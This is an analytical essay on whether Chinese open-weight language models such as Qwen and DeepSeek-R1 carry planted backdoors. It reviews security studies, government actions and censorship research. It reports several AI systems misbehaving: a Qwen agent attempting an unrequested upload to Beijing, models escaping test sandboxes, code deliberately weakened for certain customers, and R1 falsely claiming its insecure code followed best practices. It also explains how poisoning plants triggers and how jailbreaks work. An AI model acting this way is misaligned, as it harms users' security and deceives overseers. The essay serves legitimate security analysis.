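# The skeptical case on backdoors in Chinese open-weight AI models

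## What is a backdoor in model weights, and why do people fear one in Chinese models?

Large language models are the programs behind AI chatbots and coding assistants. Most of the leading American models are available only through servers run by the developer or a partner. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai let anyone download many of their strongest models, and developers all over the world now build on them. Some American officials and security researchers worry that such a model could hide a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone deliberately put into the model and that stays off until a secret signal switches it on. People who make the skeptical case accept that a backdoor is possible, but think the fear of one in these particular models goes beyond what the evidence supports.

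### What a developer publishes and what it keeps

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program turns a prompt into numbers and combines these with the weights to calculate a probability for every word fragment that could come next. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and starts again. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have between 0.6 billion and 235 billion weights, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion.

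The developer produces those numbers through training rather than writing them by hand. Starting from random values, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of some text, then adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. A second, much smaller stage, called post-training, uses chosen examples and scored attempts to turn the model into an assistant.

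An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), a Stanford study of the Chinese developers, notes that few companies anywhere also release their training data and training code. The four model families it profiles (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5) came with weights, architecture, code and a technical report. Someone who downloads one of these models can keep using it indefinitely on a computer disconnected from the internet. They can also read the value of any weight, but they cannot recover the documents the developer trained on, the examples it chose for post-training, or the behaviour it rewarded. Reading the values is of limited help because no single weight stands for a fact or a rule. A habit such as checking a password before granting access is spread across a great many weights.

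### Backdoor, trigger and payload

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a model that can act on a computer through tools such as a command line, to write a login page. The page has to look up the visitor's name in a database. Safe code treats whatever the visitor types as plain text. Unsafe code pastes it directly into the database command, so a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can read the whole customer table. In this invented example, the agent writes the safe version unless the name "Corvane Marine" appears anywhere in the project's files, in which case it writes the unsafe one.

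The company name is the trigger, and the unsafe lookup is the payload. A trigger could also be a date, a topic or a type of task, and a payload could be a command that copies files to another machine. Running the model on an isolated computer would not help Corvane, because this payload doesn't send anything out, and anyone who knows about the unsafe lookup can exploit it through Corvane's public website.

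To plant a backdoor like this, the developer adds a batch of projects to the training data. Projects that mention Corvane have the unsafe lookup as the right answer, while a larger number that don't mention it have the safe one. Training adjusts the weights until they fit both kinds of project. The developer then deletes the batch, but the association stays in the weights, without any line of code that checks for Corvane.

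Planting a backdoor takes little money or skill. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, made an open-weight model produce code that lets attackers run their own commands on the victim's machine, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Ten poisoned training examples were enough, and the work took about an hour and cost under $100. She altered a model that someone else had published, so her experiment provides no evidence about any major release, meaning weights that a developer publishes under its own name. It does show that technical difficulty would not stop a developer from planting a backdoor.

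An outsider might be able to plant a backdoor without the developer's cooperation. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. Models learn from text from the open web, where anyone can post documents. A backdoor in a Chinese or American model could therefore be the work of a third party.

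By definition, a backdoor is both intentional and dormant. Odd behaviour that training produced without anyone intending it is a training artifact. The distinction matters because tests reveal behaviour much more readily than purpose. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese organisation. This behaviour looks much like the Corvane example, but the finding doesn't establish whether anyone planned it.

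### Four problems that are not backdoors

In public debate, people often conflate backdoors with other worries about Chinese AI. Four of these worries come up constantly, and each needs a different remedy.

The most familiar worry concerns hosted services. A person who uses DeepSeek's own app, or a firm whose software sends requests to DeepSeek's servers, hands over whatever the prompt contains. According to Fedasiuk, a single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can contain up to 100,000 words, enough for a good part of a company's source code. This risk involves no hidden behaviour in the model, and running the weights on one's own machines or with a trusted cloud provider removes most of it. Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate* relays a remark made in this context by Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, that the question is who owns and operates the server,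 not who made the model. That is right as an answer to people worried about their data going to China, but it does not address Corvane, because a backdoor in the weights travels with them to any server.

A downloaded file can also contain ordinary malware. Some formats for storing weights allow a file to run program code as it loads, which can do harm before the model produces any output. Fedasiuk reports that by April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had flagged over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. He takes this as a sign that poisoned models are already a practical problem. But a count of suspicious files on a site open to all uploaders is very little evidence about whether the weights that Alibaba or DeepSeek publish contain a trigger. Security software can look for malicious code in a file, but it has nothing comparable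 to look for in the weights themselves, which are a list of numbers.

Models can also have ordinary security weaknesses. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found, in figures Fedasiuk quotes, that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks for getting around a model's safety training, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek put less effort into safeguards. Anyone can measure or exploit this weakness without knowing a secret.

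Finally, censorship is deliberate but hardly secret, since Chinese rules require it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that told researchers there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. That answer followed a known policy on a predictable subject.

### The fear at its strongest

Even without these four, there is a serious worry that a model could write secure code nearly all the time but insert subtle flaws when a specific organisation uses it. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* described this risk soon after DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025. The article drew on work at the American company Anthropic on sleeper agents, which are models with deliberately planted triggers. Ordinary safety testing often misses the behaviour these triggers set off, and trying to train it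 away can make the model better at hiding it.

Since then, models have gained more power to act. A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person follows it, whereas an agent can run a harmful command itself, so an attacker needs no human accomplice inside the victim's network. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps build a competing family of open models called OLMo, wrote in May 2025 in Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that companies worried about flaws hidden in generated code, and that models running code on a company's own systems brought the danger closer. An incident from October 2026 shows what this could look like. According to CNA, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells rival models, said it had asked a Qwen model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, and the model instead tried to send a test file to an Alibaba storage server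 in Beijing. Cohere could not tell whether anyone had intended the behaviour.

This argument singles out Chinese developers because of the state they answer to. People cite Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work" and to keep what they know of that work secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand such help, and Article 10 has them operate abroad as well as at home. Under Article 28, people who obstruct them risk up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations ill-defined and open-ended, and described the law as a move from defence to offence. The US National Counterintelligence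 and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese security laws may also compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to help with intelligence work.

The law can also be read more narrowly. Article 7 requires cooperation "in accordance with the law", and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. The information they should collect under Article 11 covers foreign-linked acts that endanger China's security, which sounds more like counterintelligence than sabotage, and the law does not mention tampering with a product. The penalties are for obstruction, and it is unclear whether a simple refusal would count.

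Which reading is correct probably matters little. A company in Hangzhou would find it hard to refuse the security services whatever the statute said, and Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports that some DeepSeek executives are under travel restrictions, which suggests the state has more direct leverage. The law is good evidence that the state could ask for a backdoor, but no evidence that it has done so. Because the law's secrecy clause would prevent a company from admitting it had received such a request, a denial would carry little information.

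### How widely the models have spread

A backdoor matters more when more people run the model. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) said Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on its platform over the past year, the largest share of any country. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5 percent.

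Other counts differ a great deal. Meinhardt and colleagues give China 17.1 percent of all Hugging Face downloads from August 2024 to August 2025, and the United States 15.8 percent. The later period explains some of the gap between the two counts, but it cannot be the main reason, because the American share more than doubled too, and the two countries' combined share rose from about a third to more than three quarters. Most likely the two calculations differ in how they treat models without a clear national home, which Hugging Face says make up about half of the platform's downloads over time. China's lead over the United States is narrow on either count. It is wider, at 44.2 to 27.9 percent, in the figures that The Decoder's *China wins the open model race and the price to pay goes* reports, which cover only popular new models.

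Downloads are also a loose measure of exposure, because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same small models. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, a size Hugging Face associates with search, tagging and document processing. Companies don't use models that small as agents on their codebases. The number of models built on a base model may be a better measure. Developers have built more than 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family, and a trigger in a Qwen base model could pass to some of them without their makers knowing. How many would inherit it depends on how heavily each developer retrained the model.

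People fear a backdoor because a Chinese lab can plant a trigger with little effort, the state can make it do so, and inspecting the finished weights would not reveal it. The model may also end up with command-line access inside firms that Chinese intelligence would like to enter. Each step is plausible, but together they establish only that a backdoor could exist.

### The skeptical case in four replies

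Skeptics answer in four ways. Each answer rests on a premise that its supporters tend to leave unstated.

1. Nobody has found one. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems. In August 2026 the journalist Viola Zhou reported that nobody had publicly documented one in a major Chinese model, even as US officials cited backdoors as grounds for restrictions; Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026) summarises her article. The premise is that if a backdoor were there, somebody would probably have found it by now, and would have said so.

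2. Discovery would ruin the lab that did it. The Chinese developers give their weights away in the hope of selling other things to the people who adopt them, such as Alibaba's cloud services. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption speeds up improvement and improvement brings further adoption. One proven backdoor could break that cycle for every Chinese lab at once. For this to deter anyone, the lab has to expect that outsiders would catch the backdoor and could show it was deliberate. The decision also has to be the lab's own, and not that of an intelligence agency or of one employee with access to the training data.

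3. Too many people are looking. Thousands of researchers and companies probe, retrain and take apart these models, and Meinhardt and colleagues observe that open release by its nature allows better scrutiny. A lab that wanted to hide something would do better to keep the weights to itself. The unstated premise concerns the kind of scrutiny. A hundred thousand developers who adapt Qwen for customer service are examining how it handles customer service, and none of them may ever type "Corvane Marine".

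4. Closed American models are no easier to check. Their users see neither the training data nor the weights, and have to take the developer's word, as Digital Trends remarks of Claude and ChatGPT. If the inability to verify a model were a reason to avoid it, it would be a reason to avoid nearly all of them. This works only if verification is the main ground for trust. Someone who trusts an American company because American courts can reach it, or because its government is their own, has a reason that the comparison leaves untouched.

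The first three replies all depend on the chance that existing scrutiny would have found a backdoor if one were there. If that chance is high, the clean record is reassuring, labs have good reason to fear discovery, and hiding a trigger is reckless. All three replies weaken if the chance is low, so they are not independent arguments. The fourth reply still holds in that case and may even be stronger, but at best it shows that American models deserve the same suspicion.

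Few skeptics claim that there is no risk. In May 2025, before most of the models now in use were released, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the Chinese models of the time were very likely very safe and that there was no evidence of tampering by the Chinese state. But he also thought that the labs could not fully convince Western companies of this without releasing their training data. He had once agreed that refusing a Chinese model was like refusing a pen because of where it was made. He changed his mind because so many companies avoided the models even when they could run them on their own hardware, although he admitted that his evidence for this was hearsay. He came to find the caution of large IT departments defensible, since they faced a risk that they could not eliminate and that many people expected to grow. He acknowledges a stake in the matter, because OLMo could gain customers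 who avoid Qwen.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute who formerly advised the State Department on China, takes the danger more seriously but still opposes a ban. He thinks no certificate can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors. He instead proposes tests and disclosure rules that would make poisoning hard enough to deter casual attackers, and a legal framework for when sophisticated attackers succeed. He argues that a ban would be unenforceable because dozens of sites host copies of the weights, and that it would also cover thousands of derivative models whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services.

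The American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which wants the United States to build up its own open models, starts from much the same facts. Its *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that the firm does not allege a backdoor in Qwen, Kimi or any other Chinese model, and that having the weights cannot prove the absence of one. Lambert could agree with both points. Sequoia considers the remaining risk possibly acceptable for many consumer products, but unacceptable for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. The disagreement is largely over how much risk a given user should accept when a backdoor cannot be ruled out, and that depends on how likely a backdoor is in the first place.

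## Has anyone found a planted trigger in a major Chinese release?

As of late November 2026, nobody had publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted a trigger in weights it released. Zhou (2026) had reported the same on 4 August in *Why Silicon Valley is divided over China's powerful, cheap AI models*, an article for the news site Rest of World.

Zhou's claim covers only published findings about the developers' own releases, not copies that other people have altered. It doesn't rule out that a government knows more in secret, or that some models behave oddly in ways nobody has explained.

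Researchers have found a fair amount of such behaviour. The American security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts touched on certain political topics (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that the consultancy Booz Allen found something similar in June 2026 when it told Qwen that a project was for the US government. Two other findings, both published after Zhou's article, are the most obvious challenges to it. Arghire reported the Qwen3-Coder result on 21 October, and five days later Cohere described the Qwen model that had tried to upload a file to Beijing. Neither report included evidence that Alibaba had put the behaviour there on purpose.

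The people who publish such findings have good reason to announce a real backdoor. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, so a proven trigger in Qwen or DeepSeek would be good advertising for either. A security company is therefore unlikely to have found one and kept quiet, but this incentive doesn't show whether any of them ran a test that could have found one.

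### HiddenLayer and DeepSeek-R1

The examination that comes up most often is by HiddenLayer, a company that sells security tools for AI models. About ten days after R1 appeared, the company published the results of a quick assessment in *DeepSh\*t* (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025).

Martin and colleagues read the code that DeepSeek had published alongside R1's weights. The weights came in a file format that holds only numbers and has no known way of running code as it loads. But to use the model, people had to turn on a setting that lets Python code from DeepSeek's page run on their machine, and that code could have done anything. They found nothing "overtly malicious or suspicious" in it, but added that DeepSeek could change the code at any time and that other people's copies might differ. Their finding is useful evidence against ordinary malware in the official release as it stood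 in January 2025. It isn't evidence about the weights, because the Corvane backdoor from the earlier example would be entirely in the numbers.

They also attacked the model with prompts. A two-year-old jailbreak still worked, and by forging the model's own reasoning they got it to deny that the sky is blue. R1 also refused to give the location of Tiananmen Square when asked in English, but gave it when asked in Chinese. The testers caught this difference because they already suspected that the topic was sensitive and thought to try both languages. They had no comparable reason to try the name of a shipping company, so this kind of testing could miss a trigger like that.

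Two months later, Evans (2025), a HiddenLayer colleague, examined the model's structure more closely in *DeepSeek-R1 Architecture*. He converted R1 into a format that shows its computational graph, the complete sequence of operations, such as multiplication and addition, that the program performs on numbers. He looked for patterns that set R1 apart and built a signature from them. The signature matched R1 and the related model V3 but none of nearly 50,000 other public models. He wanted to help companies notice when employees were running R1 without permission.

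A model's graph can reveal a backdoor made of extra operations that check for a trigger, a kind of attack HiddenLayer has described under the name ShadowLogic. But a developer can also plant a backdoor by training on poisoned examples, which changes the values of the weights and leaves the sequence of operations as it was. A clean R1 and an R1 trained to have a backdoor against Corvane would have identical graphs, and Evans's signature would match both. Evans reports no finding on whether R1 has a backdoor.

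The newsletter Gradient Flow made this result sound stronger than it was. Its *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* told readers that HiddenLayer's "deep dive found no evidence of country-specific backdoors". That is literally true, but most readers will take it to mean that HiddenLayer searched the weights for backdoors and found none, and neither of the company's posts describes such a search. Gradient Flow also quotes Jason Martin, the lead author of the January assessment, as saying "There's nothing intrinsic in the weights that says it's going to compromise you." He is right that a model on a company's own server will not send data to China by itself. But he and his colleagues had also advised against using R1 in any production system until other people had examined it more thoroughly, and people who cite HiddenLayer in R1's favour tend to leave that advice out.

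### Government tests and company checks

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has evaluated models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The figures people often quote from it in arguments about Chinese AI measure jailbreaking, as in the comparison with American models that Fedasiuk cites, and hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email.

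Neither of these tests checks for backdoors, because the examiner writes the attacks and counts how often they work. Even a perfect score would not have ruled out a trigger the examiner never typed. A large enough batch of prompts might set off a backdoor by accident if its trigger were common, but the examiner would then have to recognise that one strange answer among thousands was more than a mistake.

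NIST's 2026 work also measured skill. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House Select Committee on China, NIST judged Z.ai's newest model to be the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks. That is a reason to worry about what criminals will do with the model, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai hid anything in it.

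Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of its test environment during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. It did not try to breach other companies' websites. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had escaped their controls over the summer and attacked outside websites, so an escape alone is poor evidence of Chinese sabotage.

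Companies that adopt the models run their own checks. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a review of the House investigation for Lawfare, describes the precautions at the delivery company DoorDash. DoorDash accepts only secure file formats and checks each model file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash proves that DoorDash has the same file the developer published, but the hash would also match if the developer had planted a backdoor in that file. DoorDash also treats whatever the model writes or tries to do as untrusted, which is more useful here because it could limit the damage from a payload that nobody knew about.

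| Who looked | Model | Method | Could it find an unknown trigger in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Read the accompanying code | No |
| Martin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Attack prompts | Only by luck |
| Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | Mapped the sequence of operations | Only one built from extra operations |
| CAISI | DeepSeek and Kimi models | Jailbreak and hijacking tests | Only by luck |
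| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 | Coding tasks with political topics added | Only if the trigger was among the topics tried |
| Cohere | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Recorded an agent's actions in a sealed environment | Only if one of the tasks set it off |
| DoorDash | Several Chinese families | File fingerprints, secure formats, limits on output | No, though the limits could reduce harm |

CrowdStrike's design comes closest to a real search. Its researchers kept the coding task the same and varied the context around it, which is how a tester with some idea of the Corvane trigger would look for it. A tester without that idea needs a scanner, a method that looks for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. None of the examinations in the table used one. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* appeared in February 2026, a year after HiddenLayer's first look at R1, and Microsoft presented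 its research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

Evidence may also become scarcer. Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson, so outsiders cannot search the full version for planted triggers.

### The evidence behind the DeepSeek ban

Official warnings often give the impression that the government has found something. The most important test of that impression is the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order removing DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026, and DHS made it public on 19 October, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). The order bars agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove those they have, along with other companies' products built on DeepSeek.

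Most of Mullin's reasoning concerns data handled by DeepSeek's hosted service. DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where the authorities have wide powers over private companies. It collects personal information when people open an account, and whatever a federal employee types into a prompt may end up with Chinese intelligence. CyberScoop, in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, noted that some of these privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

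One sentence from DHS is about the models: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." In the next sentence, which TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* also quotes, DHS supports this by citing critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iOS app. The security company NowSecure found those flaws, according to TechRadar's *US Government issues order to remove all DeepSeek products*. But the app is a separate program that connects iPhone users to DeepSeek's servers. An agency that runs R1 on its own machines doesn't install the app, and flaws in the app aren't evidence that anyone tampered with a model's training. On the narrower question of whether the files DeepSeek publishes contain malware, the HiddenLayer review is better evidence than the app's flaws, and it found none.

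MeriTalk, in *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, also reports that DHS cited "forensic analyses" and warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful answers. The passages of the order that the press has quoted do not mention any planted behaviour, trigger, payload or test of the weights.

DHS's advice to agencies also suggests that the department is worried about data leaks. It encourages agencies to watch network traffic, keep better logs and flag unusual activity until they have removed DeepSeek. Those are sensible precautions against leaks, but they would do nothing about insecure code that DeepSeek had already written for an agency's website, which is where the Corvane payload would be. DHS did not tell agencies to go back and check such code.

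The ban is nevertheless broader than the reasons given for it. The Turkish technology site Tamindir, in *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026), observes that the risk section deals with models DeepSeek hosts and that the order doesn't separately address agencies running the weights themselves. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, reads the removal clause as also covering DeepSeek models on American servers, which she considers excessive because American hosting removes most of the data risk. A backdoor is one of the few dangers that would remain on an American server, so it would best justify the wider ban, but DHS described that danger only with the words "may contain".

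Mullin issued the order under a 2018 law on risks in the government's supply chain, and a department can reasonably refuse a supplier it distrusts without proof of wrongdoing. But the order is evidence of distrust, and people who cite it as a sign that DeepSeek's weights contain something are assuming a finding that DHS did not announce.

### Congress and the classified annex

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said when he announced the joint investigation in spring 2026 that the Chinese models behind American products "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (Business Standard, *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*). The committees spent seven months obtaining internal evaluation records from companies, consulting AI developers and security executives, and receiving classified briefings.

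Their published conclusion, on 20 November, was more cautious than Moolenaar's opening claim. They wrote that the models' behaviour and security properties can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren found the report "a bit handwavy" on the specific risks and remarked that hard-to-detect problems are probably a feature of any AI system. He would be unlikely to write that about a report that documented a backdoor. The chairmen drew a comparison with Huawei, whose equipment Congress later paid billions to remove from American networks after early warnings went unheeded. That comparison supports acting before there is proof, which would be an odd argument to lead with if they had proof they could publish.

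Officials may have proof they cannot publish. The report has a classified annex, and an intelligence agency that discovered a trigger would have good reasons to keep it secret. Disclosure would warn the developer, might expose a source, and would end any chance of observing who used the trigger and against whom. So officials' silence is weaker evidence that no trigger exists than the silence of security companies, which profit from publicizing what they find.

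I find this possibility hard to dismiss but also hard to give much weight. The public wouldn't hear about a classified search whether or not it found anything, and the classified annex could concern many other things. For example, one of the report's public annexes covers Z.ai and the Chinese military's cyber force, and I would expect some material on that subject to be secret. In June, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) was still urging the Department of Energy to set up a classified programme for testing Chinese systems, which suggests that its experts thought existing efforts inadequate. The agencies have also been willing to accuse these companies publicly. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and two others of distillation, as Defense One reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models'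 secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

An unpublished finding cannot support a public claim, whatever the annex contains. A government with such a finding may act on it in its own systems, but everyone else would need to know which model was involved, what triggered the behaviour and why investigators thought it was deliberate. Nobody has been able to establish intent in the public cases. Much of this would be easy to check with open weights. If officials named the model and the trigger, anyone with a copy could enter the trigger and compare the results, and the developer could not alter copies people had already downloaded.

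## Do the censorship, insecure code and upload attempts seen so far amount to backdoors?

People most often cite three findings as evidence of backdoors in Chinese models. The models censor political topics, DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code when a prompt mentioned places such as Tibet, and a Qwen model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. A backdoor has to be conditional and deliberate, and the kind people fear also benefits someone at the user's expense.

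Purpose is the hardest of these to establish. Outsiders without the training data can still ask whether ordinary training could have produced the behaviour by accident. It is hard to see how it could have produced the Corvane backdoor, in which a model writes unsafe database lookups for one shipping company and safe ones for everybody else. If testers found that pattern and it held up over hundreds of runs, they could reasonably conclude that someone had planted it, even without a confession or a leaked document.

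### Censorship

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) groups topic-based censorship with backdoors because in both cases a model behaves normally except under narrow conditions. The comparison is partly fair, since censorship in these models depends on the topic and the developers intend it.

Censorship is also easy to measure. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models out of ten on questions about Taiwan's status, in Chinese and in English. All six Chinese models failed. MiniMax M2 was one of the milder cases, scoring five in Chinese and six in English, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero in both languages. An earlier DeepSeek chat model had scored five in Chinese. The study cites this as a sign that stronger reasoning comes with more thorough censorship, but ten questions and two models are weak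 evidence for that.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how readily models help with propaganda campaigns. Chinese models helped less often than most Western ones, partly because of censorship rather than caution about propaganda. A refusal rate alone cannot show which of the two the developers intended, so the researchers also tested 50 claims that were critical of China but grounded in fact, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. DeepSeek V4 Flash went along with 96 percent of benign claims and only 18 percent of those critical of China, a drop of 78 points. The drop was 64 points for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 55 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while ten of the 19 models tested dropped by less than 10.

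Some of the censorship happens outside the models. Moonshot's servers rejected 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China with an error message, and Alibaba's did the same when Qwen3 Max was asked "Is Taiwan a country?" in the Taiwan study. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines would bypass these filters. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related gap between two versions of DeepSeek-R1. On 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of mostly Western models in every category, but the answers from a copy on Amazon's cloud did not. On American political questions, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable. A filter on one version or different settings on the other could explain the gap, but either way, tests of one version don't reliably show how another will behave.

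The weights contain censorship too. CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model without DeepSeek's app or servers, so no outside filter could have caused its refusals. When asked to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, R1 refused in 45 percent of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. Before refusing, R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, and then gave only a one-line apology as its final answer.

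*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found signs of the same thing by comparing the internal activity of different models as they process text. The researchers did not have to specify in advance which differences to look for. They found one pattern in a DeepSeek-R1 model and another in Qwen3, and labelled both "Chinese government alignment". They wrote 30 neutrally worded questions, on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom, to measure how much these patterns changed the models' answers.

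The rules behind the censorship are public. China's interim measures on generative AI, which CrowdStrike cites, require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine national unity. They also oblige providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. Because Chinese labs already train their models to follow these rules, a skeptic cannot plausibly claim that the labs keep the government out of their training. It is less clear whether they would also plant sabotage on request, because secretly harming their own customers is a much bigger step than following a published rule that binds every competitor.

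Outsiders noticed the censorship almost immediately. R1 came out in January 2025, and on 28 January the Guardian published a test of DeepSeek's answers on Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. But any Western journalist would try those topics first, and anyone who asks can see the refusal. The insecure code involved equally predictable topics, but it took until November to find because someone had to grade thousands of programs.

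Censorship is thus conditional and deliberate, and it serves the Chinese state at the expense of users who want a straight answer, but it isn't secret, as a backdoor would be. American developers also train their models to refuse some requests, such as how to make a bomb, and nobody calls those refusals backdoors. Users who don't know about the Chinese policy can still be misinformed, which is a good reason to avoid these models for some kinds of work.

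### Insecure code for sensitive customers

CrowdStrike's study deserves more attention, because insecure code can harm a user who has no interest in Chinese politics. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They varied only the instructions that told the model what it was. The plain version described an assistant that generates code, and others added a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions, collecting 30,250 answers from every model.

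Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human checked its grades on 85 randomly chosen answers and found that it was right about vulnerable code 91 percent of the time.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases when the instructions contained no added phrase. When they mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50 percent, though 43 percent is closer. R1 gave 250 answers to each version, so the Tibetan one yielded 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the plain instructions would have. This is a real difference if it holds up, but mentioning Tibet did not reliably trigger insecure code, since roughly three quarters of the programs for the Tibetan customer were still free of serious flaws.

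Individual examples looked worse. R1 wrote a secure program when asked for code to process PayPal payments. When the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet, it put secret values directly into the code, handled users' data unsafely and wrote that it had followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but the site did not check who was logged in, so any visitor could open the panel and read users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35 percent of the attempts, R1 stored passwords with weak protection or none. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

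The study has two gaps. First, CrowdStrike tested several other models, including two popular open ones from Western companies, but published their rates of vulnerable code only for prompts without the added phrases. Readers therefore can't tell whether a Western model also writes somewhat worse code for a power plant in Tibet, perhaps because the context is unusual.

The other gap is statistical, because a researcher who tries 121 versions will find some high rates by luck. The company reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. But it gives few of the underlying numbers and doesn't say whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons. The judge's errors are a smaller worry, because they would create a false difference only if the judge made more mistakes on code for sensitive customers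 than on other code.

CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow thing unintentionally changes its behaviour in other areas. DeepSeek may have taught R1 to treat Falun Gong and Uyghur activism as bad, and R1 may then have learned to respond badly in general when such words appear, including by writing bad code.

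This explanation fits the details fairly well. The affected subjects are ones that Chinese censors care about, so training with another purpose could have created the association. The effect is also a matter of degree, as one would expect of a side effect. Some of the code was broken, and a saboteur would want code that runs, because a customer who sees an error will fix or replace it. The PayPal program, for example, wasn't valid PHP code. The Uyghur website did run, which suits a saboteur better, but its administrator's panel was open to any visitor, so the owner would probably have noticed before long.

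The researchers also saw the pattern, often more extreme, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. An American model can therefore learn the pattern from R1's answers without anyone planting it separately.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the experiment on newer DeepSeek models. The closest to a replication are the Booz Allen and Qwen3-Coder findings, in which Qwen wrote weaker code for American government and defence customers. These support the idea that a customer's identity can affect how safe the code is. They are also more worrying than the DeepSeek result, because an intelligence service would want weak code at a defence contractor more than at a fan club or a community website. Emergent misalignment might still explain them if Qwen learned some hostility to the American government during training, but that is a guess, and the explanation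 fits less naturally than it does for Falun Gong.

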